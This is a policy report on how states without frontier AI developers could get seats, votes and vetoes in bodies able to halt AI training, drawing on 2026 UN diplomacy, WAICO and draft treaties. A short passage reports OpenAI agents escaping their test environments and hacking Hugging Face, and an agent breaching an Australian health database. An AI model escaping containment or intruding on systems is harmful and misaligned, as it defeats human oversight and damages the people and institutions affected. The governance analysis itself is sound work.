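# How states without frontier AI developers would be represented in bodies that can halt AI training

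## What a body that halts AI training would decide, and which states have no frontier developer

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would let an international body halt the training of the most capable models. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of those models, so most members of such a body would be voting on training that happens in other countries. The seats, votes and blocking powers these members should have depend partly on facts about the technology.

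An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights*. In a *training run*, thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights until the model becomes good at predicting the data and then at carrying out tasks. The finished weights fit in a file that anyone who holds it can copy. A *training halt* is an order to stop, or not to start, training models above a stated size or capability. Some proposals tie the order to a *capability trigger*, an agreed sign that AI has become dangerous enough to justify considering a halt, or to bring one into force.

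As of December 2026, no international body can halt AI training. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes international responses to AI as fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding, while a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. The closest thing to a universal forum is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and, according to Fudan University, will meet again in New York in May 2027. All 193 UN members can speak there, but the Dialogue cannot order anyone to stop training. Bodies with that power exist only in drafts such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The council proposed in that draft would initially consist of the United States and China.

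### Where the largest runs take place

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations. It also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only the run's share of the hardware and energy. A company also needs a data centre, and one that Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts.

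Few companies can pay for frontier training, and fewer governments have tried. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which follows chips through customs records, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and around 18% elsewhere. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training.

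The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Epoch AI expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. A council that gave Washington and Beijing one vote each would treat them as equals despite this gap.

### What a halt would involve

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments would have to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival states check all of these measures. People could keep using existing models.

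The plan targets training because training is easier to detect than running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. A halt mostly fails if it comes after a dangerous model has been trained, because even a state that deleted every copy could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

The body would therefore have to decide where to set the limit, whether a trigger has been met, what to do about a violator, and when to lift the order. It would also have to lower the limit as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the limit starts at 10^26 operations and research restrictions fail to slow this improvement, the limit must fall to a ninth of that to keep blocking the same models, after two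 years on the low estimate or a little over six months on the high one. Each cut brings smaller developers under the order, and they are spread across more countries. A rule that binds two states at first may later bind ten, which gives the other eight a reason to care about the voting rule from the start.

### Which states are outside the frontier

A *frontier state* is one where companies train the most capable models, which in December 2026 means the United States and China. Every other state is a *non-frontier state*, whether a rich supplier of chip equipment or a poor country with almost no computing power. Diplomats use *Global South* to mean the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Most non-frontier states belong to it, but the Netherlands and Japan do not, and China, a frontier state, often presents itself as a developing country.

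*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from Californian law. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because Mistral and Cohere train and release general-purpose models but are estimated to have used less computing than the threshold. Grok 4 was already at five times the threshold, and if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, either company could cross 10^26 while falling further behind the leaders. A fixed threshold is therefore easy to test and useful for sorting states in a given month, but poorly suited to a treaty.

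Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's most capable models, has its headquarters in London. On a literal reading of the test, that might make Britain a frontier state, but Schwab and colleagues place it among the states without a frontier developer. This seems right if what matters is which government could stop a training run. Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns the laboratory and controls the computing it depends on, so the US government could order a halt and enforce it. The British government would have some power because it could regulate the laboratory's London staff, but Alphabet could probably move the work elsewhere.

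The remaining hard cases train no models near the frontier but supply something frontier developers need. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. These include the machines that print the most advanced chips, made by ASML of the Netherlands, and the manufacture of those chips, by TSMC of Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's strength is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An unsigned market analysis, *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), puts two Korean firms' share of that market at about 88%. The UN panel's figure of over 60% for the three largest makers combined is less precise but safer to rely on.

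These suppliers could do a great deal to enforce a long halt, because a body that tracks chips from the factory needs the cooperation of the few governments that have the factories. They could do much less about a training run that starts next week, because its chips are already installed and withholding a Dutch machine would only affect chips made months or years later. Taiwan faces a further difficulty because it is not a UN member and many states do not recognise it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges this problem and cites a precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. That precedent solves the problem of inspection but does not settle whether Taiwan would get a vote, so Taiwan could end up without a seat even though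 it has perhaps the most leverage of any place without a frontier developer.

The Gulf states contribute land, energy and money. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the overall build-out. Under Barnett's plan, the Gulf states would have to open their larger clusters to inspectors, so a halt would constrain them directly even though they train no frontier models. A halt would also depend on customs officers in countries such as Malaysia as much as on votes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale chip smuggling.

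The Democratic Republic of Congo has very little leverage over AI companies, although it is a major producer of cobalt and of tantalum ore, both of which electronics makers use. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) cites critical minerals as one reason AI needs global governance. But ore is many steps away from a chip and has other buyers, and an embargo would likely hurt Congo's own budget well before it affected an AI company. Congo still has a claim to be heard, partly because of the pollution that mining has caused there, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) mentions. For a state with so little leverage, a formal vote could be most of the influence it ever gets, whereas the Netherlands would have to be consulted with or without one.

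Governments of large markets have another kind of leverage because they can set conditions for selling a model to their citizens. So far they have used it sparingly. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and they found no jurisdiction outside the European Union that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### What non-frontier states have at stake

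A dangerous model would spread beyond the country that trained it. The UN panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because its countries have less capacity to absorb and repair the damage. It adds that models are more likely to produce unsafe outputs in languages with little training data than in English. By this reasoning, a poor state has at least as much interest in a timely halt to training as a rich one.

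States without a frontier developer also have something to lose from a halt. AI tools have helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness. These tools are narrow systems, however, and Barnett's plan would allow small or narrow training runs and the continued use of existing general models. The main loss would be the benefits of the next models, and nobody can say how much of those benefits would have reached poor countries. The loss would be immediate only if states stopped trusting the monitoring and switched the chips off altogether, which Barnett treats as a last resort. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries outside the frontier will make their participation conditional on a share of AI's benefits. If that is right, states will bargain over access to AI as well as votes.

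Some states without a frontier developer may have no say at all. *Governing AI for Humanity* counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 were 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the Western group had joined at least one.

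The count is from 2024 and leaves out UN processes. Since then, the Global Dialogue has given those 118 states a place to speak. The count also measures attendance at meetings that committed states to little. Being left out would matter more in a body that could halt training, and a seat alone would not solve the problem. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, according to the UN panel, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A delegate with a full vote might still have to rely on evidence from the two states whose companies were being judged.

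### Seats, votes and ways of blocking

The rules of international bodies use a small set of terms. The examples below all use one imaginary council of 20 members, two of which are frontier states.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designated seat | A seat reserved for particular states, or for states that meet a test such as technical advancement | Five of the 20 seats go to the states most advanced in AI |
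| Elected seat | A seat that the members fill by a vote, usually with a quota for each region | The members elect the other 15, four of them from Africa |
| Vote weight | How many votes a member casts | With six votes for each frontier state and one for each other member, the two hold 12 votes of 30 |
| Quorum | The attendance a valid vote requires | If the quorum is 14, seven members can prevent a vote by staying away |
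| Veto | The power of one member to stop a decision alone | A halt fails by 19 votes to one |
| Blocking minority | The smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal | If a halt needs two-thirds, which is 14 votes, seven opponents defeat it |
| Double majority | A proposal needs a majority within each of two groups | A halt needs both frontier states and ten of the other 18 |
| Chamber voting | Members sit in interest groups, and a majority of any one group can block | With four chip suppliers in one chamber, three of them defeat a halt that the other 17 members support |
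| Interim order | A temporary measure that officials impose at once and that lapses unless the council confirms it | Officials stop a run on 1 March, and the order lapses on 31 March without a vote to confirm it |

A double majority that treats the two frontier states as one group gives each of them a veto, even if the treaty never uses the word, because a majority of two is two. Under chamber voting, a halt can pass over the objection of one frontier state, because if the two split, their chamber has no majority against it.

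The effect of a veto also depends on the rule that applies when the council fails to agree. If training is legal until the council votes to stop it, a veto lets the developer continue. If training above the limit is illegal until the council votes to allow it, as under a standing ban of the kind Barnett describes, a veto keeps the ban in place. A non-frontier state might sensibly accept a weak vote on starting a halt in exchange for a strong vote on ending it.

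This report uses three tests to judge each arrangement. The first is *legitimacy*, which is how far the states and people who live with a decision can regard it as fairly made, including those who had no part in building the technology. The second is *speed*, the time from a warning to an order in force, judged against the length of a training run. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, so a body that meets once a year could miss an entire run.

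*Acceptance* means that the states a decision constrains obey it and stay in the agreement. The United States and China matter most, since no halt works if either refuses, but other states must accept it too. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to have their chips tracked. If enough chips end up in such states, tracking breaks down, and the frontier states can no longer be sure that nobody else is training in secret.

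## What governments outside the frontier sought and obtained in 2026

No government has voted on a training halt. The closest evidence of how non-frontier states would vote is what their leaders asked for in 2026, when AI became one of the main subjects of UN diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, compared with only five statements four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a later UN count of 135 leaders, up from three in 2017.

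Recent incidents explain some of this. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. During the September meetings, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A halt on training ordered that week could not have undone either breach, since the models already existed, but the second breach affected a country that trains no frontier models.

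### What seven governments said in September

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the simplest case for representation when she told the Assembly that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her remarks along with those of ten other governments. The "opportunity" she described could mean a vote, a role in drafting, or a consultation whose results the drafters ignore.

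The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa wanted a part in making both the rules and the technology. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", and backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to help countries build their own AI capacity. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to the Reuters report *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026). She also objected to standards from abroad that developing countries had no adequate part in writing. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules".

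Both governments brought up their minerals. Lamola wanted more of the ore processed in Africa, and Suminwa linked cobalt to AI infrastructure. Minerals give them little leverage over a training run, so this is mainly an appeal to fairness, and also a claim to a share of the industry. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, neither government asked for AI to slow down.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

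This fear is reasonable about a halt in particular. A limit of 10^26 operations would leave today's frontier models with the companies that have already trained them and stop newcomers from training rivals. Pakistan was unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its own training run, but it might have bought from a new competitor elsewhere, and a halt would leave it fewer sellers to choose from. A halt would also keep the leaders from pulling further ahead, so the gap between Pakistan and the United States might end up smaller than it would without one. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the treaty has any terms on access to existing models. A government with Pakistan's view might vote for a halt if it got something in return.

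Nigeria and Argentina would be much harder to win over. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in a statement he delivered for President Bola Tinubu, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to what it could do for health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected on principle, arguing that government control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised that Argentina would not regulate preemptively, which is what a training halt would do.

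India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. In the passage quoted, he did not oppose a limit on the largest training runs. But because that limit would have to fall over time, a country that wants to build its own models has more to lose from later cuts than one that only buys them.

These speeches suggest that the states that own none of the companies but share the danger cannot be relied on to form a majority for caution. If all 193 UN members had one vote each and a halt needed two-thirds of them, or 129 votes, 65 opponents could defeat it. Africa has 54 states, so if all of them followed Nigeria, they would need only 11 more.

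These governments would not all follow Nigeria, and their speeches are weak evidence of how they would vote. None of them faced a proposal with a numerical limit. Nigeria is far from training a model with 10^26 operations, so it would give up little at first by agreeing to that limit. A serious accident could also change governments' positions within a week. Still, the speeches differ too much to treat "the Global South" as one voter with one interest. Pakistan's condition and Argentina's refusal would require quite different negotiations, and Argentina's refusal might not be negotiable.

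### The Call for Control

Some governments outside the frontier wanted an institution to deal with the danger. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories demand that companies test models before release and give independent evaluators the access they need to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

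The third demand comes closest to a body that could halt training. The signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds would function only partly as capability triggers. Crossing one would lead to a meeting, but the signatories do not specify what the states could do there, which might range from issuing a statement to ordering a halt.

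Even a guaranteed meeting would improve on present arrangements, under which a government that wants to discuss a dangerous model has to persuade others to put it on an agenda. If the rules required the institution to call the meeting, no frontier state could prevent the discussion by refusing to take part. This would work only if someone other than the developer could establish that a model had crossed the threshold, which is presumably why the signatories included verification in the same sentence. The meeting would also happen sooner, because diplomats would not spend weeks arguing over whether to hold it.

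Unlike the draft treaties that researchers have written, the text has no list of members, no voting rule and no veto, and it does not say whether "states" means all states or a council of them. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign. The text also says only "explore", so a government could sign in good faith and decide, after exploring the matter, that it did not want the institution.

The 22 signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Sorted into the UN's regional groups, they are lopsided:

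| UN regional group | States whose leaders or ministers signed at launch |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Pacific | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | Estonia, Latvia, Moldova |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

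Some states on the list have leverage over AI. The Netherlands has ASML, and the United Arab Emirates has money and data centres. The list also includes Kenya and South Africa, so it is not limited to rich countries. But more than half of the states come from the Western group, and Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were all absent at the launch. Other leaders can still add their names.

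Neither the United States nor China signed. The appeal therefore shows that a coalition supports some kind of institution, but not that the two states whose companies it would monitor would accept it. The signatories also seem to have had countries like Pakistan in mind, because they promise stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

### The Bridgetown summit

Two months later, some of the same demands came up in the Caribbean, the region with no signatory. On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua dispatch *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Mottley told them that safety and inclusion go together, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems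 cannot protect its people from them.

The summit's formal outcome was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed working together to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

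A regional computing pool could serve representation as well as development. Governments in the region could use it to run models and test them in local languages, so their delegates would not have to rely entirely on results from American and Chinese companies. Training a frontier model takes at least 10,000 chips, so a pool would have to be very large before anyone could train one on it. If a pool did become that large, inspectors enforcing a halt would need access to it, and Caribbean or African governments would be hosting inspectors themselves. The proposal has no published budget or schedule. Funding of this kind can be part of a bargain over limits, as it was in the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but nobody at Bridgetown offered it in exchange for a vote or for compliance.

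António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to draw up a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he considered international oversight necessary for humanity to keep control of the technology. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. The list does not include a power to stop training, and Guterres said that his aim was "not to stop innovation".

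The deadline is less firm than it sounds, because the call issued from Bridgetown only asks states to begin discussions, and the one-year target is Guterres's own. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor who has made no commitments will have about eleven months to meet it.

Mottley also endorsed a power that a small state could use without waiting for a treaty. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it should be a condition of the sale. Her government could in principle write this into its own contracts, and no other state could veto its use. The switch would protect Barbados against a misbehaving system that Barbadians were using. It would do much less if a company's AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, the other case put to her, because the agent could be running in a data centre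 abroad. It could not stop training, and a company told to leave a market the size of Barbados would lose very little money.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed a version that would cover more customers. He told the summit by video that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the text. If the European Union set this condition for access to its market, frontier companies would have a strong reason to comply, but the rules would be European and Barbados would still have no vote on them.

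The Finnish and Barbadian efforts were starting to join up. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. This connection would matter more if it brought signatures from Latin America and the Caribbean.

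### The seats that already exist

By the end of 2026, states without frontier AI developers had also obtained seats in two UN bodies and in a new organisation led by China.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts and do not represent governments. Under the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that created the panel, the secretary-general runs an open call and recommends 40 people, considering regional and gender balance, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality, so Americans can make up at most 5% of the panel, although the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

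More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate argued that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. China and many American allies voted in favour. The United States could not block the panel because each state has one vote in the Assembly and none has a veto. But the panel needs only the US government's tolerance, whereas a halt would require that government to send officials into American data centres, which an Assembly vote would not achieve.

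The panel could still be useful to a body that did have the power to halt training. Its experts might judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments without laboratories would have somebody other than the developer to ask. It has been fairly quick so far, publishing its account of July's Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened in September. Two months is tolerable for advice on a nine-month training run, but too slow for stopping an agent that has already escaped.

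The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the widest forum. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended its first meeting, from 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations. Thirty UN members evidently sent nobody. Guterres has said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. He cannot have meant this literally, because all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI, in 2024. If he meant talks outside the UN, the figure is consistent with an earlier count of 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent initiatives, and most of those countries have now attended the Dialogue.

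The Dialogue meets only once a year. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both UN bodies, told Stokel-Walker that a review in 2027 or 2028 could "potentially give it more teeth" for working on norms and principles. Even then, it would be far from able to order a halt to training. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft of the founding resolution, also covers only non-military AI. A halt body that inherited this restriction would have no say over a training run that a government declared to be military, and both frontier governments would have a motive to do so.

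China created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founders signed its charter in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 29 founding members. The number was 38 by August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres said at the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

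Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the members' council approves applications. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: 16 from Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The United States is not on the list, and neither are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose firms supply much of what frontier developers need.

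WAICO's voting rule is generous to its small members because each member has one vote. China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's, and China has no veto. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who analyzed the charter article by article, explains that the council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members the quorum would be 26, and if exactly 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision and nine could defeat one. For the original 29 members, Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14 unless somebody abstains.

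China has considerable influence by other means. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization and hosts its headquarters, and the charter lets the council accept money from governments, companies and individuals on top of members' dues. The charter takes effect after only three ratifications. This worries Magliveras because an organisation of three would have a quorum of two, so one vote could decide a matter if the other member present abstained. China had ratified the charter by November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. Members can leave on a year's notice.

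A formal right to outvote China also matters less when the organisation decides few issues on which China would mind losing a vote. WAICO's functions are to match suppliers of AI with customers, build capacity, coordinate standards and strategies, and support open-source development, all in the civilian domain. Magliveras thinks it might one day produce binding rules. Its functions do not include stopping a training run, and adding that one would presumably need the consent of China, the member that has the AI companies.

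The seven governments from the September debates are spread across these arrangements in no obvious pattern:

| Government | Position in September 2026 | Signed the Call for Control at launch | On SESEC's list of WAICO members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should be able to shape the rules | No | No |
| Pakistan | Open to pacing, if it does not become gatekeeping | No | Yes |
| DR Congo | A part in writing standards, and a fund for capacity | No | No |
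| South Africa | An African stake in the rules | Yes | Yes |
| India | Each nation develops its own models | No | No |
| Nigeria | Rejects "paranoia" about AI | No | No |
| Argentina | No preemptive regulation | No | No |

Of the seven states in the table, only South Africa has both signed an appeal led by two Nordic democracies and joined WAICO, which is led by China. Kenya and Kazakhstan, which are not in the table, have also done both. According to Stanciuc, Washington was telling countries to choose at the time. Doing both is a sensible way for a non-frontier state to keep its options open, and it means that a future halt body could not simply count WAICO's members as China's votes.

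None of these three bodies can order a halt. Their roles are limited to reporting (the panel), discussion (the Dialogue) and coordination (WAICO). The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. On 23 September it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it puts dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise within more people's reach. On that argument the Council could conceivably order a halt one day. But the United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto such an order, and the Council has no inspectors for data centres and no procedure for judging a model. Pakistan and Congo, which held two of the Council's ten elected seats in 2026, spoke at the meeting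 but had no means of overriding a veto.

### What the leaders did meanwhile

Guterres told the September meeting that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies would be among those a halt affected, urged governments to cooperate. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and President Donald Trump dismissed concern about AI risk as a "hoax".

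Kratsios's objection applies beyond the UN, because any body that could halt American training runs would be a form of global AI governance. It therefore counts against every arrangement in which other states vote on a halt. American policy could change, and by November Trump was talking about guardrails. But as a statement of that policy in September 2026, the objection leaves little room for a voting body that Washington cannot block.

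The Center on International Cooperation describes China as responding from the opposite position, and China has consistently backed a role for the UN. China also did not sign the Call for Control. It supports the UN as a place to discuss AI but evidently does not support a new institution that verifies what companies are doing, and its own WAICO has no power to do so.

The United States and China did talk to each other about AI. In July, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Шанхайская симфония* (2026) that they were planning high-level consultations for September on the risks of the most advanced models. In September, after a summit, the United States announced a regular bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen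 in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

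These talks do well on two of the tests used here, because two governments with a direct channel can react to an incident in hours, and any agreement between them already has the acceptance of both frontier states. They are weak on legitimacy, because no non-frontier state had a seat and an unwritten agreement leaves other states no text to hold either side to. A private bargain also would not bring in the chip suppliers and data-centre hosts whose help a long halt would need.

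Britain plans to work through the G20, a group of large economies that is broader than the bilateral talks but narrower than the universal forums. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the General Assembly in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control, and he warned that the point at which AI improves itself without human direction may be near.

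The G20 includes both frontier states, along with Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, and its roughly twenty delegations can negotiate a text faster than the UN's 193 member states. But it works by consensus, so either frontier state could block or weaken the compact. Nothing announced so far would empower anyone to stop a training run.

Its membership also gives the seven governments from September very unequal representation. South Africa, India and Argentina have their own seats, which gives Milei a chance to block what he called preemptive regulation. Nigeria and Congo have only the African Union's shared seat, and would first have to agree on a position with more than fifty other governments, including South Africa's. Pakistan and Barbados have no seat. Britain could invite them as guests, but the members would still decide whether there was a consensus.

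## Three draft agreements: fifteen seats, two seats, and a coalition without the leaders

Researchers have drafted agreements that would create a body able to halt AI training, in enough detail to show how a vote would go. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, published two of them in 2025. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The first draft came out with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the second followed in November. MIRI's technical governance team prepared the first, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and also wrote the second, but the two drafts give states without frontier developers almost opposite positions.

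A third proposal, from two other AI safety organisations, assumes that neither the United States nor China will join at the start and examines what the rest of the world could do without them.

### What the two MIRI drafts prohibit

Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 operations from the day the agreement takes effect, without waiting for AI to reach a particular capability or for a vote to start the halt. The council would vote on whether to lower the limit, exempt a project, inspect a suspicious site, punish a violator or, eventually, let larger runs resume.

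The limit is very low by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, so a halt on these terms would probably bind developers in France and Canada immediately, as well as those in the United States and China. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

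States without frontier developers would be voting on AI training in their own countries as well as in California and Beijing. Their universities and start-ups would need permission for much smaller projects, which gives these states a stronger claim to a vote than they would have under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

### Fifteen seats and no veto

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with two political bodies, a conference and a council. Every member would have one vote in the conference, which would meet at least once a year. The conference would adopt the budget, elect part of the council, and revise the technical annexes on the council's recommendation.

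The Executive Council would have 15 members. Five designated seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The other ten would be elected seats, spread across regions, with two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote and none would have a veto. If all 15 take part, the votes work out like this:

| Decision | Votes needed to pass | Opponents needed to defeat it |
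|---|---|---|
| Order an inspection at short notice | 8 | 8 |
| Keep a lower training limit in force | 8 | 8 |
| Find a violation and call for sanctions | 8 | 8 |
| Exempt a project from the limit | 10 | 6 |
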